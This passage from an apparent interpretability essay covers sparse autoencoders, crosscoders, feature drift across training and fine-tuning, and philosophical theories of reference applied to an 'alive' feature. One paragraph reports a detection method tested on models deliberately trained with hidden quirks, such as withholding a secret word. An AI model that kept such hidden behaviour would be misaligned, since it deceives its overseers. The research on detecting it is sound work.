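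The choice of text can also suggest a pattern that isn't there. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used four collections of text to find which sentences most strongly activated individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who had seen only one of these collections could have confidently given the neuron a label that didn't fit the others.

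The researchers then tested how easily people find such patterns. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how they had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the top-activating sets for 25 neurons and 82 per cent of those for 33 random directions, but in only 14 per cent of 29 random sets of sentences. Patterns appear even along random directions partly because the model places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours with something in common. The pattern changes from one collection to the next because each collection occupies its own region of the space. If a researcher inspects two checkpoints with a single collection, part of the agreement between the checkpoints' top examples may therefore come from the collection.

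The BERT study was small and looked at neurons and random directions. Researchers designed SAEs to find better directions, but later work has found related problems in them. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, though the two differed on some tests of whether latents could control specific behaviour.

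The survey also describes absorption, in which the examples that activate a latent most strongly fit its label, but the latent misses some of the other cases the label covers. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, a latent for words beginning with S was inactive on the word "short", and a more specific latent for "short" was active instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this because the penalty is smaller when one latent is active than when two are.

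An "alive" latent could similarly be inactive for patients on heart-lung bypass if a more specific latent for heart surgery had absorbed it. The model's own activation might still extend along the "alive" direction, so a researcher should measure that as well as the latent's activation. Similar directions don't guarantee that a latent works. In one artificial test that the survey reports, an SAE recovered 22 known features with cosines above 0.90, but 2 of the corresponding latents were inactive whenever their feature was present. In a deliberately degraded SAE, up to 17 latents failed in this way.

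### How crosscoders misreport what two models share

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways in which the original crosscoder loss can make a shared concept look as if it belongs to only one model. The first, called complete shrinkage, affects concepts that are much weaker in one model than in the other. Suppose a concept, when present, adds 5 units to B's activation and 0.8 units to A's, and the penalty weight λ is 2. For each checkpoint, training minimises (s − x)² + 2x, where s is the concept's true contribution and x is the reconstructed one. The best x is s − 1, or 0 if s is less than 1. The crosscoder therefore reconstructs 4 units at B and none at A. The relative decoder norm is 1, which wrongly marks the concept as exclusive to B.

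The other error is latent decoupling, in which a concept that both models have gets a separate latent for each. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because it is the same for one shared latent, f(‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖), as for two separate latents with the same activation, f‖dᴬ‖ + f‖dᴮ‖. Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder on two versions of Gemma 2 2B, the original model and the chatbot made from it by further training. They found pairs of supposedly exclusive latents, one for each version, that pointed in exactly the same direction. They also measured how well each of the 3,176 latents that seemed exclusive to the chatbot could explain the original model's activations. By this test, most of them weren't exclusive.

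Minder and colleagues corrected the problem by dropping the penalty and keeping only the strongest latent activations in each batch of text. This almost eliminated both errors. They then inserted latents into the original model's activations to measure how far this moved its predictions towards the chatbot's. The half of the latents that the new crosscoder ranked as most specific to the chatbot cut the difference in predictions at the start of a reply by half, while the remaining latents cut it by only 6 per cent. They acknowledge, however, that they can't distinguish a new latent from an old one that has become active on different inputs, which is the kind of change seen in the hospital rows.

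Crosscoders can also wrongly represent a concept exclusive to one model as shared. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* tested them on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, and they consistently learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. The paper therefore reserves some latents for each model in advance. On the artificial data, this recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually also produced more false alarms. To check exclusivity in real models without relying on the crosscoder, the paper trains a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's, uses it to translate a latent's direction, and steers both models. If both then behave the same way, the latent wasn't exclusive.

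Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, explain why small differences are particularly easy to miss. A rare change adds very little to the reconstruction error, so the limited number of active latents goes to common features that both models share. Suppose, for example, that the "alive" feature's directions at A and B both have length 1, and no other latent helps to reconstruct it. The best single activation for the ventilated patient is 3.85, halfway between A's reading of 6.8 and B's reading of 0.9. This leaves an error of 2.95 at each checkpoint, and the two squared errors sum to about 17.4. If one passage in 100,000 describes such a patient, this adds less than 0.0002 to the average squared error per passage, so representing the difference would barely reduce it.

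Kassem and colleagues therefore added a loss term for the error in reconstructing the difference b − a, and let only the non-shared latents reduce it. They tested the method on ten models trained to have particular quirks, such as treating a false claim as true or withholding a secret word. The method found latents that controlled these quirks, whereas earlier crosscoders had found none with comparable effects.

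Training a crosscoder on two copies of the same checkpoint would be a simple control for false differences, since any latent that appeared exclusive to one copy would be an error. To measure how often a crosscoder misses real differences, one could plant a small change in a known set of passages, such as those about ventilated patients, and count how often the crosscoder classifies the affected latent as simply shared.

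### How far separately trained SAEs agree

Two SAEs can learn different features even when they are trained on the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same layer of the same model, using the same text in the same order. Only the SAEs' random starting weights differed. They used an algorithm to pair the latents one to one so as to maximize their average similarity, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder's reading vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with cosines of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of latents passed in Pythia 160M, and 30 per cent in the larger Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one SAE were missing from the other eight.

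Many of the unmatched latents had clear interpretations. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well. Its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

Published figures for agreement vary widely, partly because researchers count differently. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three measures, the loosest of which averages each latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent in the other SAE. The survey cites a comparison of two small SAEs in which 94 per cent of latents had a partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same low figures when they took each latent's nearest neighbour, so their method of counting isn't the main reason the figures are low. They also found that larger SAEs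 agree less, and that SAEs with a penalty on activations agree more than those that keep a fixed number of the strongest activations.

Disagreement between SAEs may matter less if it is mostly about unimportant latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that recur across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms. As groups, however, they cover similar subspaces from run to run, so the SAEs seem to divide the same information in different ways. Suvorikova and colleagues likewise found that latents with only about 10 per cent of the total squared activation accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the discrepancy between SAEs.

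An important exception occurs among the latents with the largest effects. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that, on average, 47 of the 50 GPT-2 latents whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in another run. They traced this to a single direction that accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied. An SAE can build this direction from many combinations of latents, and each run produces a different combination.

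Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training the SAEs and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. For crosscoders trained on Pythia 1.4B, it rose from 3–4 per cent to 83–93 per cent. Agreement across all the latents in an SAE hardly changed, staying between 44 and 68 per cent.

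A failed match between two checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed, because two SAEs for checkpoint A alone could leave more than half of their latents unmatched. To show a change, a researcher should count how many latents go unmatched between two SAEs for A, then check whether clearly more go unmatched between an SAE for A and one for B.

### What a good match rules out

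A successful match is better evidence than a failed one. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically within about 0.02 of zero, and even the best of a million random directions would rarely score above 0.1. The "alive" feature's cosine of 0.97 could not be a chance alignment between random directions. It could still be misleading if a single direction dominated the layer, because any two latents that lay mostly along that direction would have a high cosine. Removing the direction before comparing the latents would rule this out.

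High activation similarity rules out large differences in response, provided the researcher measures the activations separately at each checkpoint. If the match holds across several collections of text, it is also unlikely to come from the quirks of any one collection. High causal similarity makes it unlikely that training has replaced the feature with an unrelated one or given it an entirely different use on the text tested.

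The activation score can be high even if the feature at B doesn't respond to some of the inputs that activate it at A. Suppose the feature has the same activation at A and B except on a few inputs, where it is active at A but inactive at B. If those inputs account for a fraction p of its total squared activation at A, the similarity is √(1 − p), so a score of 0.99 allows p to be about 2 per cent. The feature's activation is 6.8 for ventilated patients and about 9.5 for healthy people, so the score could be 0.99 even if one in 26 of the passages that activate it at A described ventilated patients and it responded to none of them at B. Such passages are much rarer than that in ordinary text, so the score would stay above 0.99. On a test set in which half of the passages that activate the feature at A described ventilated patients, the score would drop to 0.81.

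## What happens to matched features in training and fine-tuning

Researchers who follow a feature through training must first decide what counts as the same feature at each stage. Some identify it by a shared activation, others by a similar pattern of activations or by an unchanged direction. A method can't show a change in whatever it holds fixed. None of the studies below compared a network with anything outside its text, so they could show a change in reference only if reference depends on how a feature responds or what role it plays.

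### How features form in pre-training

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) held the activations fixed. For each of two Pythia models, one small and one larger, they trained a single crosscoder on 32 snapshots, from the random starting weights to the end of training at step 143,000. They measured a latent's strength at each snapshot by the length of its decoder vector, and checked this measure with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations.

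Some latents existed in the random network and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training, and usually lasted for more than 60 per cent of the snapshots. Latents that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction latents, which help the model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

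Around step 1,000, the directions of most latents changed abruptly, ending up nearly at right angles to their old ones. After that they rotated slowly, and the final directions still resembled those from just after the turn. Because the activation is shared across snapshots, the crosscoder treats a latent as the same before and after the turn. The crosscoder may have tracked a stable feature as its direction changed, or joined two unrelated directions that happened to help with the same inputs. Separate readings at each snapshot would help distinguish these cases. Without them, the design could detect a latent appearing or fading, but not a change in the inputs that activate it.

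Ge and colleagues could detect role changes because they estimated each latent's effect on several tasks at every snapshot. One task was to choose the right verb after phrases such as "The teachers near the desk". Latents for plural nouns appeared first, followed by latents that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Three latents each contributed most to the correct answer at different points in training. A latent can therefore keep its label for most of training while its importance to a task rises and falls.

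In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) avoided the shared activation by training separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of two small Pythia models. They paired latents at neighbouring checkpoints if their activations on 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5, without comparing their directions. About 50 latents in each model stayed matched through most of training. By step 1,000, their activation patterns already correlated strongly with the final ones, but their directions barely resembled the final directions.

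Some of the stability in the activations comes from how the latents were selected, since a latent whose responses changed sharply would not have been matched. A sample of 20,000 tokens would also probably contain no mention of anything as rare as a ventilated patient. The change in direction is harder to attribute to the method, because nothing in the method made it more likely.

Stecher and colleagues then restored these latents' step-1,000 directions in the finished model. In the smaller model, the prediction error rose by 0.96 nats, about as much as the 0.90 nats from removing the latents altogether. (An increase of one nat typically cuts the model's probability for the correct token to about 37 per cent of its previous value.) The later layers had learned to use the new directions, so the old ones no longer worked. This doesn't show that the latents meant something different at step 1,000,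 because the later layers were also different then.

### When a latent becomes causally important

Bayazit and colleagues measured how much each latent contributed to grammatical agreement at each checkpoint. For a test sentence with one correct and one wrong continuation, they used the score

m = log p(wrong) − log p(correct)

A latent's indirect effect, IE, is the score with the latent's activation set to zero minus the ordinary score. It is positive if the latent helps the model choose correctly. Since there are too many latents to remove one by one, they estimated the effects from gradients. The relative indirect effect at checkpoint j is that checkpoint's share of the total:

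RelIEⱼ = |IEⱼ| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|)

One comparison used three checkpoints of Pythia 1B, trained on 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A latent for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students" and "bloggers", had relative effects of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at these checkpoints. Indirect effects of 0.01, 0.34 and 0.15 would give these figures, since each is divided by their sum, 0.50. Effects a hundred times smaller would give the same figures, so the measure shows at which checkpoint a latent mattered most but not how much it mattered.

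Because the formula uses absolute values, it can also miss a complete reversal. If a latent had an effect of 0.2 at one checkpoint and −0.2 at another, both checkpoints would get the same share, although the latent helped with agreement at the first and interfered with it at the second. Apart from such reversals, the measure directly tests for role change on the chosen task. It can't detect a response change, because it too relies on a crosscoder. A figure as low as 0.02 may mean that the model has hardly encoded the property yet, or that it has encoded the property but doesn't use it for agreement.

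### Old directions on new inputs

Researchers studying fine-tuning can instead hold the directions fixed by training an SAE on the original model and applying it unchanged to the fine-tuned one. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Feature Drift* for six pairs of models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the chat model its developers made from it. The researchers trained SAEs on an early, a middle and a late layer of each base model. Each SAE had 65,536 latents and used the 100 strongest on any token.

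These SAEs worked nearly as well on the chat models as on the base models. The share of variance their reconstructions missed rose by about 5 per cent when Galichin and colleagues switched from web text to chats, and by another 2 to 3 per cent when they switched from the base model to the chat model. SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9 per cent better, with only a quarter as much training text.

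The simplest explanation would be that chat training barely changes the activations. To test it, they ran the same web text through both models of each pair and kept only the tokens for which the two activations had a cosine below 0.9. Depending on the layer, this was typically about 13 to 17 per cent of tokens. They then calculated two ratios for these tokens. The explained ratio is:

ER = avg‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² / avg‖x_chat − x_base‖²

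Here x_base and x_chat are the two models' activations on the same token, and x̂_chat is the base SAE's reconstruction of the chat model's activation. A ratio below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation is. The ratios ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

The intersection ratio compares the set of latents active in the base model, F_base, with the set active in the chat model, F_chat. It divides the number of latents in both sets by the number in at least one:

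IR = |F_base ∩ F_chat| / |F_base ∪ F_chat|

This ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active latents, the two models share about 18 of them at a ratio of 0.1 and about 67 at a ratio of 0.5.

Galichin and colleagues conclude that the chat model still uses the old directions, but that they become active on different inputs, a change they call feature drift. In a case study of refusal, they report that some existing latents start responding to harmful requests after chat training and contribute to the model's refusals.

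The explained ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is mostly a check that the old dictionary still works on these tokens. When two activations have a cosine below 0.9, the squared distance between them is at least 19 per cent of the chat activation's squared length. An SAE that missed 10 per cent of that squared length would therefore score at most 0.53, whatever made the activations differ. A base SAE also has no latent for anything that exists only in the chat model. If chat training had added a new direction, the SAE could have approximated it by mixing old ones, because it has many more directions than the space has dimensions.

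The intersection ratio is better evidence of a response change, but it counts the weakest of the 100 latents as much as the strongest, so some of the turnover may come from latents that barely made the list in one model and barely missed it in the other. It also covers only tokens that the researchers picked because the activations differed. A useful comparison would be how far the ratio falls when the base model's activations are moved the same distance in a random direction.

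*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) used the same kind of frozen SAE and found that fine-tuning changed the latent activations much more than the raw activations. One version of Gemma 3 1B learned from 2,000 examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In a late layer, its raw activations had an average cosine of 0.960 with those of the original model, but the cosine between the latent activations was 0.557. An activation that keeps its length but has a cosine of 0.96 has still moved by 28 per cent of that length. Latents in these SAEs also switch off below a threshold, which can turn a small movement into a large difference. Still, a researcher who looked only at the raw activations would have missed most of the change in the latents' response.

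### Existing concepts or new ones

Galichin and colleagues say that fine-tuning "recombines existing concepts rather than learning new ones". This assumes that a latent that keeps its direction still represents the same concept. For a role theorist, a latent's meaning depends partly on what activates it, so the same results could show old directions representing new concepts. The data don't support one description over the other, because both sides agree about which directions stayed the same and which inputs activate them.

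We also describe some changes in a person's responses as changes of meaning, but not others. Someone who learns that a certain mushroom is poisonous will think of danger when they see it, but few people would say that their concept of danger has changed. If they began to call everything expensive "dangerous", we would probably say that the word had acquired a new meaning for them. The person's responses change in both cases, and a measure like the intersection ratio would fall in both.

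Chat training could produce changes of the first kind. For example, if a chat model treats ordinary web text as something a user has sent, an old latent for requests might become active on much more of that text and still stand for requests. If tests showed that the latent's effects had stayed the same, I think "an old concept applied to new cases" would be the better description. But a strict holist would count even the new cases as a change of meaning. And someone who thinks training history fixes reference could say the reference had stayed the same even if the effects had changed too.

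### When later layers read a feature differently

The reverse can also happen, with a property staying readable in the activations while its effects change. The simplest place to see this is the last step of a language model, the readout, which multiplies the final activation h by a vector w for each token in the vocabulary. The product is the token's logit, the score that determines its probability. As He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, point out, a change in a logit between two checkpoints has three parts:

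Δ(h·w) = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

The first part comes from the activation and the second from the readout, while the third needs both to change. To isolate the second, He and colleagues kept the activation from one checkpoint and applied the readout from another. After "The keys to the cabinet", an early checkpoint of Pythia 1B ranked "is" above "are". Applying the final checkpoint's readout to the same activation reversed that order. Since the activation was identical, the whole difference came from the readout.

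In the larger Pythia 6.9B, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural by step 512, when the model's choice of verb was still at chance. The swap is weaker evidence because, although it raised the early checkpoint's accuracy on agreement from 0.800 to 0.925, accuracy dropped to 0.566 when the researchers first rotated the final readout to line up with the early one.

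Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* that a fine-tuned model can stop producing an expression long before it loses the ability to interpret it. They trained small models on an artificial language in which each symbol could expand into several equivalent expressions, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of those expressions. In one experiment, the fine-tuning text left out half of the expressions, and the models soon almost stopped producing them. But when one of the missing expressions appeared in the input, the models still represented it in nearly the same way as its equivalents and used it to predict what came next. This ability began to decline only after orders of magnitude more training.

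Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, would roughly double the time before the models stopped producing the expressions, but quadruple the time before the representations deteriorated. A model trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar delay. Luo and colleagues could detect changes in both role and response because they measured the models' output separately from their internal response to each expression. The role changed first, and only partly, since the expressions lost their link to output but remained useful for prediction.

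A feature's effect can also shrink because the feature itself has become weaker. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) studies continual learning, where a network learns a series of tasks. It measures how strongly a task's readout w relies on a feature's vector φ by the product w·φ. Suppose w and φ both start as (1, 0), so their product is 1. If later training turns φ to (0.6, 0.8), the product falls to 0.6, although φ keeps its length. If training instead shrinks φ to (0.6, 0), the product is also 0.6. In the first case, a new readout along (0.6, 0.8) would recover the signal completely. In the second, a stronger readout would restore the product but also amplify interference from any overlapping features.

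Masip and colleagues tried to determine whether features had weakened or were being read differently in an image-recognition network that learned five pairs of categories in turn. Using a crosscoder, they found that the features most important to earlier tasks stayed active, but their contribution to those tasks changed. They then rebuilt each old readout to follow the features' new directions. This restored accuracy on the first task but made little difference to the others, so weakening was probably the main cause of the forgetting. They describe the experiment as preliminary, but it is a good reason not to assume that a feature with less effect is just being read differently.

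Some researchers try to prevent features from changing. In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) add a penalty during fine-tuning for each latent's drift, defined as the average absolute change in its activation according to a frozen SAE. One version of the method measures drift on stored examples from earlier tasks. This limits how much the latent's activation changes on those examples, but layers after the monitored one can still use the latent differently. The penalty also applies to changes that correct a mistake. If the stored examples included a passage about a ventilated patient, the drop in the "alive" feature's activation from 6.8 to 0.9 would count as a drift of 5.9 on that passage, even if 6.8 had been wrong.

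*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides the closest real parallel to the "alive" feature. It tested whether language models could judge negated statements, such as that a city is not in a certain country. The score measured how well a model's preference for "true" separated true statements from false ones. A score of 0 is chance, a negative score means the model tends to rank false statements above true ones, and the highest possible score in this test was 4.54. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, raised OLMo 2's score from 0.80 to 3.36 and Apertus's from −0.88 to 4.54. Yet linear probes could tell true negated statements from false ones perfectly both before and after fine-tuning.

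In one of the two models, OLMo 2, fine-tuning changed more than the readout. Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the original ones. In a middle layer of OLMo 2, activations on the words of the statement alone transferred 82 per cent of the improvement, so fine-tuning had changed how the model represented the statement itself. In Apertus they transferred at most 23 per cent, and most of the improvement came from activations on the words after the statement. A perfect probe score before and after fine-tuning shows that the information was available both times, but not that the model encoded it in the same way.

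Laubrock also fitted probes on simple statements without negation and applied them to the negated ones. Before fine-tuning, these probes ranked the negated statements the wrong way round, scoring −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. They seem to have ignored the "not" and responded to whether the city and country belonged together, though imperfectly, since a probe that always got the pairing right would have scored −4.54. After fine-tuning, new probes fitted in the same way scored 0.69 and 3.05. The simple statements are true exactly when they pair a city with its own country, so the two properties always occur together, as heartbeat and consciousness did in checkpoint A's text. The direction in the original models may have represented truth but failed to handle negation, or it may have represented the pairing, in which case many of its apparent mistakes about negated statements were correct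 responses to the pairing.

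## Whether a changed world model changes what a feature refers to

Historians reading Newton on mass or an eighteenth-century chemist on air find familiar words in theories that scientists have since given up. Either the old writers had false beliefs about the things we now call by those names, or they were writing about something else. The same two interpretations are possible for the "alive" feature, since checkpoint A linked life to a beating heart and checkpoint B links it to a working brain.

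### Old words in new theories

Thomas Kuhn argued that a new theory can change what the old words refer to. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he says that physics students learn "force", "mass" and "weight" together, from examples and from laws that contain the words, rather than from definitions. They therefore learn at least one law as part of learning what the words mean. One student might learn "mass" from Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, and later find by observation that gravity is proportional to mass. Another might learn "mass" from the law of gravity and find the second law by observation. Both students apply the word to the same things and accept the same laws.

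The two students disagree only if observations contradict their predictions. Suppose the moon's orbit departs from the predicted one. The student who learned "mass" from the second law can consider changing the law of gravity, but can't give up the second law without changing what "mass" means. For the other student, the reverse is true. If neither change is enough, physicists have to revise both laws, and Kuhn thinks the old vocabulary can't express the result. The terms in the new laws apply to the world differently, even though the laws may look like revised versions of the old ones. Kuhn calls such theories incommensurable, meaning that no single language can express both in full, so a historian can learn the old vocabulary but can't translate it.

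Rivadulla (2004) notes in *The Newtonian limit of relativity theory and the rationality of theory change* that physicists regard Newtonian mechanics as a limiting case of relativity. This suggests that both theories describe the same quantity when they refer to mass. In a passage that Norton (2017) quotes in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, Kuhn argued that the two masses can't be identical, because Newtonian mass is conserved whereas Einstein's can turn into energy.

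Putnam and Kripke gave samples priority over laws in determining what a word refers to. Putnam (1973) argued in *Meaning and Reference* that people apply "water" to the samples around them and intend it to cover anything of the same kind, whatever the nature of that kind turns out to be. The word therefore already applied to H₂O in 1750. Kripke made a similar claim about gold. If its yellow colour turned out to be an optical illusion and gold were actually blue, we would have been wrong about gold but would still have been talking about it.

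Kuhn thinks this works well for "gold" but not for "water" as chemists used it in 1750. They counted being liquid as essential to water and treated ice and steam as different substances. H₂O covers all three, so to pick out what those chemists called water we have to say "liquid H₂O". If we need two properties, we also need a reason not to add more, and Putnam's theory was meant to work without our having to choose which properties are essential. McDowell, in *Externalism without Essentialism*, argues that Putnam can't guarantee reference across theories unless he accepts that substances have essential properties. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, describes the opposite complaint, that causal theories make reference too easy. For example, if "phlogiston" referred to whatever is involved in burning, it would refer to oxygen, although chemists now say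 phlogiston never existed.

Hartry Field took a position between Kuhn's and Putnam's. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, the Newtonians' "mass" partially referred to each of two quantities. The argument has four steps:

1. Relativity distinguishes an object's proper mass m₀, which is the same at any speed, from its relativistic mass m₀/√(1 − v²/c²), which grows with its speed v. (The speed of light is c.)
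2. Newtonians believed that an object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and also that its mass is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass fits only the belief about momentum, and proper mass fits only the belief about observers.
3. Nothing else in how Newtonians used the word favoured either quantity. At 300 metres per second the two differ by about one part in two trillion. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, relativistic mass is 1.25 times proper mass, but no Newtonian had measured anything moving that fast.
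4. "Mass" therefore partially referred to both. A Newtonian sentence is true if it is true of both quantities, false if it is false of both, and otherwise neither.

Philip Kitcher argued that a term's reference can vary from one use to the next. His example was "dephlogisticated air", Joseph Priestley's name for a gas he had collected. When Priestley reported how the gas felt to breathe, he was referring to what he had collected, which was oxygen. When he used the phrase to mean air with its phlogiston removed, it referred to nothing. *Genes* (Kitcher 1982) traces each use of a term to an initiating event, either contact with a thing or a decision to refer to whatever fits a description. A term's reference potential is the set of such events that its users accept. Scientists try to refer to the same things as others do, to natural kinds, and to things they can specify. When these aims conflict,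 they don't always give priority to the same one.

Other chemists at the time seem to have had little trouble telling Priestley's uses apart, so the distinction doesn't seem to depend on our hindsight, even though Priestley himself didn't see it. According to *Reference, Natural Kinds and Elements*, "dephlogisticated air" translated almost exactly into the rival theory's names for oxygen, although "dephlogisticated" alone had no equivalent.

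### Four verdicts on the "alive" feature

These positions lead to four verdicts on the brain-dead patient on a ventilator, for whom the feature's reading was 6.8 at A and 0.9 at B.

| Verdict | A's reading of 6.8 | Reference from A to B | Theories that support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| B corrected A's mistake | Wrong | Unchanged | Causal-chain theories; Lewis's theory, if one property is clearly the most natural |
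| A meant heartbeat and B means something else | Right | Changed | Conceptual-role theories, including Kuhn's |
| A partially referred to both | Neither right nor wrong | Narrowed to one property | Field's theory; teleosemantics, if training rewarded both properties equally |
| There is no fact until someone interprets | Depends on the interpretation | Depends on the interpretation | Interpretationism |

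The samples in A's training text are not enough to show that B corrected a mistake. The people in those samples had beating hearts, working brains and much else in common, so "the same kind as these" fits several properties. Kitcher raises this problem for a speaker who points at a tiger and names its kind, since the animal is also a carnivore and a mammal. He answers that the speaker's readiness to withhold the name from other carnivores and mammals determines which kind it names. Applied to A, this test favours heartbeat, because A's reading was low for the patient on heart-lung bypass and high for the ventilated one. Someone who holds that B corrected a mistake should therefore appeal to the surrounding community, whose doctors and ordinary speakers may not have used heartbeat as the criterion.

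The same readings support the conclusion that A meant heartbeat. But Norton gives a reason not to infer a change of reference from every change of theory. If a term's possible referents are very different from each other, a somewhat different theory will still fit the old referent best. Kuhn held that Copernicus changed the meaning of "earth", because his opponents had meant something that stays in place. Norton replies that both sides meant the thing they were standing on, since nothing else came close to fitting. He says the same about mass, but Field's argument casts doubt on this, because relativity has two quantities that fit Newton's use of the term almost equally well. Medicine likewise has more than one candidate for what "alive" refers to, and legislators in different places have chosen different ones. A modest change in the network could therefore be enough to change which one the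 feature refers to.

Partial reference suits A's training text, which never separated heartbeat from brain function. But Newtonians had no settled response to objects moving near the speed of light, whereas A produces a reading for any passage we give it. A role theorist has to count those readings as part of the feature's role, but a teleosemanticist can dismiss them as side effects because training never rewarded or penalised them. We could also adapt Kitcher's view and say that the feature stood for heartbeat when later layers used it to predict a pulse, and for consciousness when they used it to predict a conversation. How later layers use the feature would then have to replace the intentions that Kitcher relies on, since a feature has none.

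Interpretationists can accept everything said so far and still deny that it settles what A's feature refers to. A cardiologist might find it most useful to read the feature as a heartbeat detector, and a philosopher studying A's errors might read it as a poor detector of life. Brigandt (2005) gives this view some support from biology in *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change*, where he uses the term "homology" to argue that causal links don't fully determine reference, even for natural kinds, and that adding descriptions of the referent is not always enough.

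### Three routes to hidden drift

A feature can change on cases that are rare or have not yet come up. Kuhn's two students agree about everything they observe while Newton's laws hold, but they are already committed to different answers if the laws fail. Similarly, later training could leave the "alive" feature's readings unchanged on a large test set and alter them only for patients on ventilators. Healthy people would stay at the top of the list, and the match would remain close. If role fixes reference, the feature could refer to something different before anyone had written a passage that revealed the change.

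Later layers can also use an unchanged feature in a new way. Suppose the feature's readings are identical at both checkpoints on every possible input, but the text added after A consists largely of wills, pension files and court records. At B, the later layers mainly use the feature to predict what officials will do. On a teleosemantic theory that emphasises how a system uses a state, the feature might now stand for being legally alive. Now suppose a court has declared a long-missing sailor dead, but the sailor is alive on a remote island. A passage about the sailor gets the same high reading at both checkpoints. That reading is correct at A but an error at B, because officials will treat the sailor as dead.

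Finally, the source of the training data can change. Kuhn argues that the standard examples from which people learn a term change over time, sometimes too much to count as minor adjustments. Aristotle's followers thought that force moved a thrown stone but not a falling one, while Newton's students learned that force moves both. Kuhn therefore replaces the single baptism at the start of a causal chain with repeated acts of naming.

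In the earlier example, doctors in two countries use different criteria for life, and neither country's texts mention a ventilator. If a model trains first on text from one country and then on text from the other, the feature's readings and effects could stay the same. But if the feature's reference depends on the doctors behind the most recent text, the reference will have changed. A role theorist who confines role to the network would say that nothing had changed. An externalist who gives more weight to the original text would agree that the reference was unchanged, but for a different reason.

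### Learning that looks like drift

The opposite error is to treat every large change of role as a change of reference. Chemists originally fixed the reference of "acid" by labelling sample substances, before they could describe what acids had in common. They later learned to identify acids as compounds that can supply hydrogen ions. Kitcher holds that the word still refers to the same things, although how it refers to them has changed. A feature for acids could change in a similar way if its links to sour tastes weakened and it gained links to hydrogen ions. A measure of role might then give a low score to two features even though both refer to acids.

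Kitcher allows that everyone in a community might wrongly deny that a thing has some property and still refer to that thing, provided that they don't use the false belief to fix the reference. By the same reasoning, A might have connected life to heartbeat in thousands of ways and still have had a feature for life, if none of those connections fixed what the feature stood for.

*Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth* (Schurz, 2011) discusses a theorem that gives a more general reason to expect continuity. The theorem concerns two theories that succeed in the same domain. Under certain conditions, the terms responsible for the older theory's success correspond, within that domain, to terms of its successor. Schurz applies this to phlogiston and mass. By analogy, A and B both predict ordinary text about living people well, so we would expect A's feature to have a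 counterpart in B. But the theorem covers only the domain in which both theories succeed, and A fails on ventilated patients.

### Change of belief and change of meaning

To tell drift from learning, we seem to need the analytic–synthetic distinction, which separates links that are part of a meaning from links that are only beliefs. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) doubted that this distinction exists. He argued that we test our statements against experience as a group. When a prediction fails, we can keep any statement if we change enough of the others, and we can give up any statement, even a law of logic, so meaning alone doesn't protect any statement from revision. If someone gives up "everyone with a beating heart is alive", we have no principled way to say whether they have changed their concept of life or a belief about life.

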